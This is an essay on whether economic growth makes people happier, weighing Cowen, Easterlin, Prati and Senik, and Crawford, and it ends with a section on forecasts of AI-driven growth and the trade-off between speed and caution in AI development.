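Cowen has argued that happiness surveys understate the benefits of wealth because people in poorer countries use words differently. He said on Conversations with Tyler that Kenyans told pollsters they were fairly happy with their health care, but only because they were used to a lower standard.

On its own, this doesn't answer Easterlin, who agrees that richer countries are happier. It would help Cowen if the meaning of the answers also changed within a country as it grew. His example is ambiguous. Kenyans who are used to a modest clinic may really be content with it, which would be hedonic adaptation. Or they may be less content than a Dane who gives the same score, because they set a lower standard for a top score. If people's standard for a top score rises over time, the same score comes to stand for a higher level of happiness. This scale shift would hide real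 gains in happiness, whereas adaptation would mean that the gains had faded.

Plant thought that a large shift in how people use the happiness scale was unlikely. He suggested that people take 10 to mean the happiest a person can realistically be, and he cited memory research from 2020 as evidence that individuals keep the same scale throughout their lives. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik, the economists who did that research, have since explored the possibility that the scale does shift. In *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?* (2026), they argue that people judge their lives against the possibilities in the world they know, so a 10 becomes harder to reach as those possibilities improve. Plant's account of the scale could lead to the same conclusion, because the level of happiness a person can realistically reach may also rise.

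Prati and Senik compare how satisfied people said they were at the time with how satisfied they later remember being. After allowing for errors of memory, they treat the remaining gap as a sign that people now use the scale differently. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 in 1980 and rates it 7 today, but says that on today's scale her life in 1980 was a 5. By this method, her satisfaction has risen by two points. With this correction, well-being in American surveys from 1959 to 2008 rose substantially and roughly in line with GDP, though how closely depends on assumptions about the shift in the scale.

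Other results make the correction more believable. Ukrainians reported about the same life satisfaction in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion, but the corrected figures show a large fall. Life events such as the birth of a child explain 1.5 to 2 times as much of the variation in corrected scores as in uncorrected ones. Most people Prati and Senik asked thought their own idea of a 0 or a 10 had changed somewhat.

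But the woman in the example may have been just as happy in 1980. Looking back, she may think of her cramped apartment and forget how she felt living in it, which is how Easterlin explained such memories. Prati and Senik acknowledge that the data fit both explanations, that no study has definitively separated the two, and that their own doesn't estimate how much each contributes. If the scale shifted, their American series shows how much happier people became. But it covers only one country, so it can't show whether faster-growing countries gained more.

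Even a small shift in how people use the happiness scale could hide much of growth's effect. Suppose the true effect is 0.4 points per unit of log income, but surveys find 0.1. A country that grows one percentage point faster than others for 28 years gains an extra 0.28 units of log income. Its scale would need to drift by only about 0.08 points (0.3 × 0.28) more than other countries' scales to hide the difference. With about five surveys per country over that time, researchers would struggle to rule out that drift.

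### What the surveys leave out

Cowen's strongest reply is that surveys also miss everyone who has died. He told Wiblin that wealth would look much better if pollsters could question people who died because nobody had invented the right medicine. People who rate their lives at 7 and live to 80 have twice as many years at that level as people who give the same rating and die at 40, but a survey would show the same average for both groups. In 1851, a newborn in England and Wales had less than a 40 percent chance of living to 60. According to Crawford, the figure is now over 95 percent.

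Growth may not explain all of the gain in life expectancy. O'Connor argues that life expectancy rose as health and sanitation technologies spread, regardless of GDP. That weakens the case for raising a particular country's GDP, but not the case for progress, since people first had to develop those technologies. The larger limitation is that a rich country cannot repeat the gain. Where more than 95 percent of newborns already live to 60, further growth can save far fewer of them from an early death than it could in 1851.

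If growth in rich countries also helps poor ones, as Cowen argues, Easterlin's test misses part of the benefit, because comparing countries can only detect gains that go mainly to the fastest growers. A new vaccine that spreads everywhere, for example, may improve life just as much in countries that are barely growing. Average life satisfaction rose by nearly half a point over 28 years in the 54 countries that Easterlin and O'Connor took from the World Values Survey. Shared technology may explain some of that rise, but so may better government, and Gallup's shorter series shows almost no rise.

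Cowen's examples fit the surveys badly, however. He said on Conversations with Tyler that people in China and India are "clearly much better off" because of recent growth. But life satisfaction in China fell during the 1990s before it recovered, and India's trend in the Gallup data implies a fall of more than a point between 2006 and 2018. To defend his claim, Cowen has to rely on other good reasons, such as longer lives and better food, rather than on the happiness surveys.

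### Wealth and other values

Cowen is a pluralist, so he can accept that happiness has not risen and still think growth worthwhile. Wiblin asked him to imagine harmless drugs that made life ten times as enjoyable. Cowen answered that a pluralist might not consider such a life better, because it would contain more pleasure but less of everything else. He thinks wealth gives people more of whatever they value, including art and liberty. A rich society can pay for orchestras and telescopes, which may be worth having even if they don't raise anyone's reported happiness.

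One might conclude that a pluralist has stronger reasons to want growth than a utilitarian, who wants to maximize total well-being. If the utilitarian equates well-being with happiness, the paradox threatens most of their case for growth in rich countries, while the pluralist loses only one of several reasons.

But pluralism also adds reasons against growth. Growth can destroy old neighborhoods, minority languages and wild places, and a pluralist can count each of these as a loss even if it makes nobody less happy. Whether the pluralist's case for growth is stronger overall depends on how much each value matters, and Cowen offers no weights. This is a problem for anyone who argues that growth should outweigh nearly everything else. Denmark may do better than Burkina Faso on almost every value, but the choice between 2 and 3 percent growth in Denmark is much less clear.

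### Crawford's alternative to happiness

Crawford accepts, for the sake of argument, that growth doesn't make people happier, and concludes that happiness is the wrong standard. He thinks surveys come closer to measuring the "first derivative" of well-being, meaning how fast it is changing, than its level. When he was 17 and living in his parents' basement, he felt his life was going well. In his mid-40s, he would judge the same situation very differently. He also argues that if surveys were the right measure, marrying, losing a job or having a child would not matter either, because people often return to their usual mood afterward.

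If surveys mainly tracked recent change, fast-growing countries should score higher than slow-growing ones. In the Gallup data that Easterlin and O'Connor use, income per person grew by 1.7 percent a year in developed countries and 3.2 percent in less-developed ones, yet richer countries tend to score higher. Crawford said only that surveys are "closer to" a measure of change, which leaves room for the scores to partly reflect the level of well-being. But if they do, he cannot treat a flat trend simply as a sign of steady improvement.

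Long-run trends raise a similar difficulty. Happiness has risen over long periods in most of the countries O'Connor discusses, but a measure of recent change could keep rising for decades only if life kept improving at an ever faster rate.

O'Connor has a different explanation for the high scores of rich countries, which Easterlin called a head start. The countries that industrialized first were also the first to adopt worker protections and safety nets, which made people happier. Germany introduced social insurance in the 1880s, when its income per person was under $4,000 in 2011 dollars. On this account, growth contributed little directly to happiness. That probably understates its role, since a modern health and pension system costs much more than Germany could have afforded then.

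Instead of happiness, Crawford adopts value fulfilment, a theory developed by the philosopher Valerie Tiberius. On this view, a life goes well to the extent that a person achieves what they value, such as a good marriage, an honest character or a new car. People still have to choose their own values, but technology and wealth give them the time and means to pursue them. Working hours fell from 60–70 a week in 1870 to 35–40 by 2000. A 20-year-old man in 1931 could expect to spend about 39 percent of his remaining hours working, compared with 23 percent today. In the United States, the high school graduation rate rose from 9 percent in 1910 to 80 percent in 2012.

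These large improvements would be worth having even if they left happiness scores unchanged. But they are only evidence that people have more opportunities. A shorter working week gives people time to see friends or learn the piano, but some will spend that time alone and bored.

Crawford admits that "we have no way to directly measure human well-being," but says we can be confident that it is rising when measures such as life expectancy and literacy are all improving. Indirect evidence is acceptable, but a testable theory also has to allow for evidence against it, and Crawford doesn't explain what to conclude if people live longer and get more schooling but have fewer close friends.

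Researchers could test value fulfilment more directly by asking people what they most want from life, such as having children or working in the field they trained for, and checking years later whether they got it. But the treadmill could return in a new form if richer people set themselves more ambitious goals. They could achieve more than their grandparents did and still fall just as far short of what they wanted. Crawford would probably count the achievements, since he thinks people can accumulate values "without limit". Another measure is the share of their goals that people reach, and Crawford's figures on working hours and schooling do not show whether that share has risen.

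## What does the argument imply for growth driven by AI?

Cowen built his argument around economies that grow by 2 or 3 percent a year. Some AI developers now expect growth several times faster. Cowen doesn't, and his reasons matter for judging how much good AI-driven growth would do and how much a society would lose by being careful with AI.

### How fast the economy might grow

In Sana's podcast episode *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, Cowen predicts that AI will raise American growth from roughly 2 percent a year to about 2.5. He thinks people and institutions will hold it back. Government, nonprofits, higher education and the worst parts of health care make up at least 40 percent of the economy by his estimate, and startups may need a generation to displace the incumbents. Electricity took 40 years to spread, and the computing boom of 1995 to 1998 raised productivity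 growth by only about half a point. Cowen grants that AI is far better than the software of the 1990s, but says "the quality of AI is not the bottleneck". Even solutions to famous problems in mathematics wouldn't do much for living standards, he says, until someone turned them into products, which need testing, regulatory approval and public trust.

Even half a percentage point of extra growth from AI would matter. Cowen told a New York audience that it would keep the $39 trillion national debt manageable, according to *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

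Many people in the industry expect far more. The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas collect some of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested 10 to 15 percent a year, and one of his researchers advises people to plan for an economy that doubles in a year. Anthropic's own scenarios are more cautious. Diane Coyle quotes them in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) as 2.4 percent a year ("modest"), 5.4 percent ("substantial") and 15.4 percent ("extreme"). Cowen's forecast is close to the modest scenario.

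Moll and Imas think growth of 4 to 5 percent is a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years than double digits, though they don't offer it as a forecast. They have bet that American growth per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. They accept that standard theory allows explosive growth. Normally each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many workers to use it, but machines that replace workers remove this limit. But for growth to reach double digits, automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever it made cheap, and AI would have to speed up research.

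The economist Charles Jones explains the delay through "weak links". A desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is that much more productive, because a person still has to decide what to compute. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that growth will accelerate, but only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the remaining human steps.

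These arguments make 15 percent growth look unlikely, but they don't fully support Cowen's estimate of 2.5 percent. Suppose growth stays the same in half the economy. The other half would then have to grow only one point faster to produce his half-point boost. If it grew five points faster, the whole economy would grow at 4.5 percent, which is in Moll and Imas's range. The extreme scenario would require that half to grow almost 27 points faster, and its share of spending would probably shrink as its products became cheap. Coyle notes that electricity is now only about 2 percent of British GDP.

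Collison sounds closer to the developers than to Cowen. He sees "at least a reasonable chance" that people will look back on the first quarter of 2026 as the start of the singularity, the point at which AI makes change too fast to predict. His evidence, according to CEOInterviews' *Patrick Collison on AI singularity*, is that more businesses joined Stripe in 2025 than in earlier years and that they were doing better on average. CEOInterviews also reports that he told Stripe's 2026 conference that "the entire economy is replatforming" because of AI. But companies that choose an online payments firm are a poor guide to hospitals or government offices. Moll and Imas suspect that people in technology often extrapolate from their own surroundings in this way.

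### What the growth would be worth

The table shows what would happen if each rate lasted for twenty years. The last column uses the estimate from comparisons of individuals, 0.4 points of life satisfaction per unit of log income.

| Scenario | Annual growth | Income multiplies by | Rise in log income | Rise in life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost from AI | 2.0% | 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
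| Anthropic, modest | 2.4% | 1.6 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Cowen | 2.5% | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic, substantial | 5.4% | 2.9 | 1.05 | 0.42 |
| Anthropic, extreme | 15.4% | 17.5 | 2.86 | 1.15 |

The extreme scenario adds about 27 times as much output as the modest one but only six times as much satisfaction. Cowen's half point of extra annual growth adds about 0.04 points of satisfaction over two decades. If the long-run link between growth and happiness is as weak as Easterlin thought, all these gains in satisfaction are smaller.

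The averages also assume that everyone's income grows at the same rate. Anthropic's extreme scenario includes 12 percent unemployment, and 18 percent among people who do cognitive work. If everyone started with the same income and a tenth of the population received all the gains from the extreme scenario, that tenth would become about 166 times as rich, but average log income would rise by only 0.51, barely more than in the modest scenario with equal shares. Cowen expects many more billionaires, but he thinks poor people will also be much better off because AI services will be cheap or free. If he is right about the poor, their gains would add more to well-being than the billionaires' fortunes.

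Crawford would object that past incomes are a poor guide to what future inventions will be worth. In *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, he asks whether life could become ten times better for people who already have running water and plenty of food. He points out that the average American reached this standard of living only in the mid-20th century. He is right that comfortable people may not know what they lack, but this doesn't show that the next inventions will matter as much as plumbing did.

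Medicine is the most promising case. Cowen expects that within about forty years AI will help cure nearly everything that kills people, and he argues that this will hardly show up in growth figures. A new cure lowers the price of survival from infinity to a finite sum, and no sensible growth rate describes that change. Ten extra years of life at a satisfaction of 7 add 70 points in total, while the substantial scenario's gain of 0.42 points adds about 34 over 80 years. The extra decade is therefore worth about twice as much as the scenario's gain, if a life at zero on the scale is worth nothing to the person living it.

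Cowen's rule relies on measured wealth and Wealth Plus moving together, but he now expects them to diverge. He also thinks much of AI's benefit so far is unmeasured leisure, because employees who finish a four-hour memo in ten minutes often keep the saved time for themselves. A government guided by GDP growth could therefore neglect the benefits Cowen cares about most.

### Work, meaning and what the productivity is for

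Coyle complains in the Bennett School of Public Policy essay that economists study how AI might raise productivity but rarely ask "what the higher productivity will be for". Growth, in her account, comes from solving problems that people care about, and once a technology has solved one cheaply, it stops driving growth. People had to work three hours to buy an hour of good reading light in the mid-19th century and less than half a second by the late 20th, so nobody now expects cheaper lamps to transform the economy. She predicts that people will value human relationships, trust and handmade things more. Neither Cowen's pluralism nor a growth target settles which problems a society should have AI work on first.

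In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind in July, Cowen (2026) predicted that people would be "drenched in meaning" because they would have to rebuild almost every human institution. He expects many to gather data for AI systems, take part in experiments or teach other countries how to use AI. He thinks leisure will increase eventually, but people will work harder first, since those who learn to use AI early will have an advantage. He compared this to retirement. John Maynard Keynes predicted a 15-hour week, but people worked long hours when young and had more years off when old.

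Cowen's examples show that people will be busy, which isn't quite the same as having a meaningful life. An 18-year-old who works long hours for fear of falling behind may find the work exhausting and pointless. Cowen himself called the meaning exhausting, and he didn't promise that the rebuilding would go well. He said that the older buildings of Buffalo, New York, are beautiful and that the ones that replaced them after the Second World War are "horrible and ugly".

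Cowen is more worried about adjustment than about mass unemployment. He argues that even if AI becomes better at every task, people will keep jobs through comparative advantage, because it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave other work to humans. This is a good reason to expect jobs to exist, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay well. Cowen expects the biggest losers to be lawyers, consultants and other professionals who did well by following the rules. In the talk, he supposed that two-thirds of them might lose their position over 20 to 25 years.

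They would hardly be poor. Cowen jokes that they will have to move to Houston and manage part of an energy company. But Lichtenberg reports that he told the New York audience that losing status hurts people more than gaining it helps them. If so, a large reshuffling of status lowers average well-being even when nobody's income falls. Cowen may regard this harm as temporary, since he thinks most Americans will find the new world more normal and perhaps happier, but his case for growth should still count it.

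Crawford is more confident about work. His newsletter, The Roots of Progress, now has a section called "Intelligence Age". In the introduction to *AI can dramatically expand human agency*, his answer to what people will do in that age is "Anything we want". He expects people to move up into management, and eventually into governance, while AI does the work they oversee. Crawford (2026) describes his own experience of this in *As we may vibe*. He had been too busy to write software for years, but with AI agents he built a to-do app and an arithmetic game for his young daughter. With three or four agents running at once, he spent all his time reviewing their work and deciding what they should do next.

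This fits value fulfilment well, since AI let Crawford achieve things he wanted but had no time for. But his role as a manager of AI agents may not last. He says he could manage them only because he had spent almost twenty years in the technology industry, and he expects that within about a year there will be whole teams of agents that need little more than a client's vague idea. Most clients would then have less to manage than he did.

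In June 2026 Crawford explained that he doesn't let AI draft his essays, partly because the results are bland. He also said that writing builds his knowledge, and that he couldn't be a public intellectual without it even if AI produced perfect essays. Some people will feel the same about teaching, carpentry or mathematics, and AI can take away part of what they valued in that work even when it supplies the product.

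### Speed or caution

Cowen's duty covers only sustainable growth, so by his own argument a serious risk of catastrophe is a reason against faster growth. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone above 10 percent. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes this figure and suggests that people make up such numbers because the question is too complicated to follow. Nobody can measure the risk, but we can ask how large it would have to be to outweigh the benefits of faster growth.

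Suppose that racing ahead produces growth of 15.4 percent for twenty years but carries some risk of extinction, while a careful approach safely produces 5.4 percent. Someone who wants to maximize expected output should race unless the risk is above 84 percent. Someone who looks at life satisfaction after twenty years, starting from 7, should refuse any risk above about 9 percent. (Satisfaction would reach 8.15 on the fast path and 7.42 on the careful one, and extinction counts as zero.)

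Even 9 percent is too high for someone who cares about later generations, because the careful economy can catch up. Growing at 5.4 percent, it would reach the same income about 34 years later. If growth then leveled off and humanity would otherwise last 1,000 years with a steady population, the delay would reduce all future well-being by about a quarter of 1 percent. The loss rises to about 0.7 percent if better medicine would have given everyone who dies during the delay another ten years of life. Faster growth is therefore not worthwhile if it adds more than about 0.7 percentage points to the risk of extinction. If Hubinger's 10 percent is right, slower growth would only have to remove about a fifteenth of that risk to be worthwhile.

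The calculation depends on rough assumptions, and the choice is rarely so simple. But Cowen's own forecast suggests that caution would sacrifice even less income. If institutions are the bottleneck, better models will not raise growth much in the next few years. Delaying his half-point boost to annual growth by two years would leave income about 1 percent lower than without the delay. Jones adds that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner, because damage to one link can cause great harm. A criminal with an AI that is superhuman at programming could attack the financial system or a virology lab long before the average hospital had learned to use it well.

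Cowen has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could act on. The writer Matthew Yglesias replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* (2026) that they have mostly advised investors to buy, and that tips such as "buy Nvidia" have paid off well. The worriers believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone. Investors can profit from the first belief, so the worriers look like optimists in financial terms, which Yglesias finds "a little embarrassing" for their side.

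Yglesias has the stronger argument. Nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will die out, and a 10 percent chance of extinction is a weak reason to sell shares that may rise sharply in the other 90 percent of cases. Cowen's challenge is more useful for smaller disasters, such as cyberattacks that destroy economic value, because investors could bet on those and collect if they were right.

Cowen also doubts that anyone can slow AI down. In the DeepMind talk he expected political movements to try, but said that developers could work from other countries and that he didn't see how anyone could keep a more productive technology out of the market for long. In August 2026 he wrote in The Free Press that "not much" could stop or significantly slow AI. He argued that even if the current boom is a bubble, the technology will survive it, as the internet survived the crash of the early 2000s. He thinks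 strong AI will probably do more good than harm, though he told the DeepMind audience that anyone facing such a large change should be agnostic and therefore worried.

If Cowen is right that slowing AI is impossible, there can be no duty to slow it. But how hard it is depends partly on what governments do to prepare. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They accept that competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone, much the same problem Cowen describes, and treat this as a reason to coordinate. Cowen's forecast, published after the statement, doesn't settle whether such tools are worth building.

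Neither Collison nor Crawford appears to have taken a public position on the statement, though Crawford does take the danger seriously. In a digest that February, he discussed research from Anthropic suggesting that AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI determinedly pursuing the wrong goal. He doubted that this would hold as AI became more coherent, and found the older worry about wrong goals no less troubling. The same digest reprinted a call for stronger defenses against cyberattacks and pandemics, and a complaint by Dean Ball, a former fellow of Crawford's institute, about a New York bill that would require annual impact assessments from real estate brokers who use AI.

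A government can make it easier for brokers and doctors to use existing AI while asking developers to take more time over the next generation of models. This combination is attractive to followers of Cowen, because he thinks slow adoption is what limits growth, while the most powerful new models bring most of the risk of catastrophe.

It is harder to say how much AI developers should slow down. Amodei has called for pacing the frontier but still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, quotes this in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and disagrees. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused to join, Lifland would want research to resume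 only as fast as needed to keep China from taking the lead. A slowdown that let a less careful country take the lead could make a catastrophe more likely, and Cowen's principle would then count against it.
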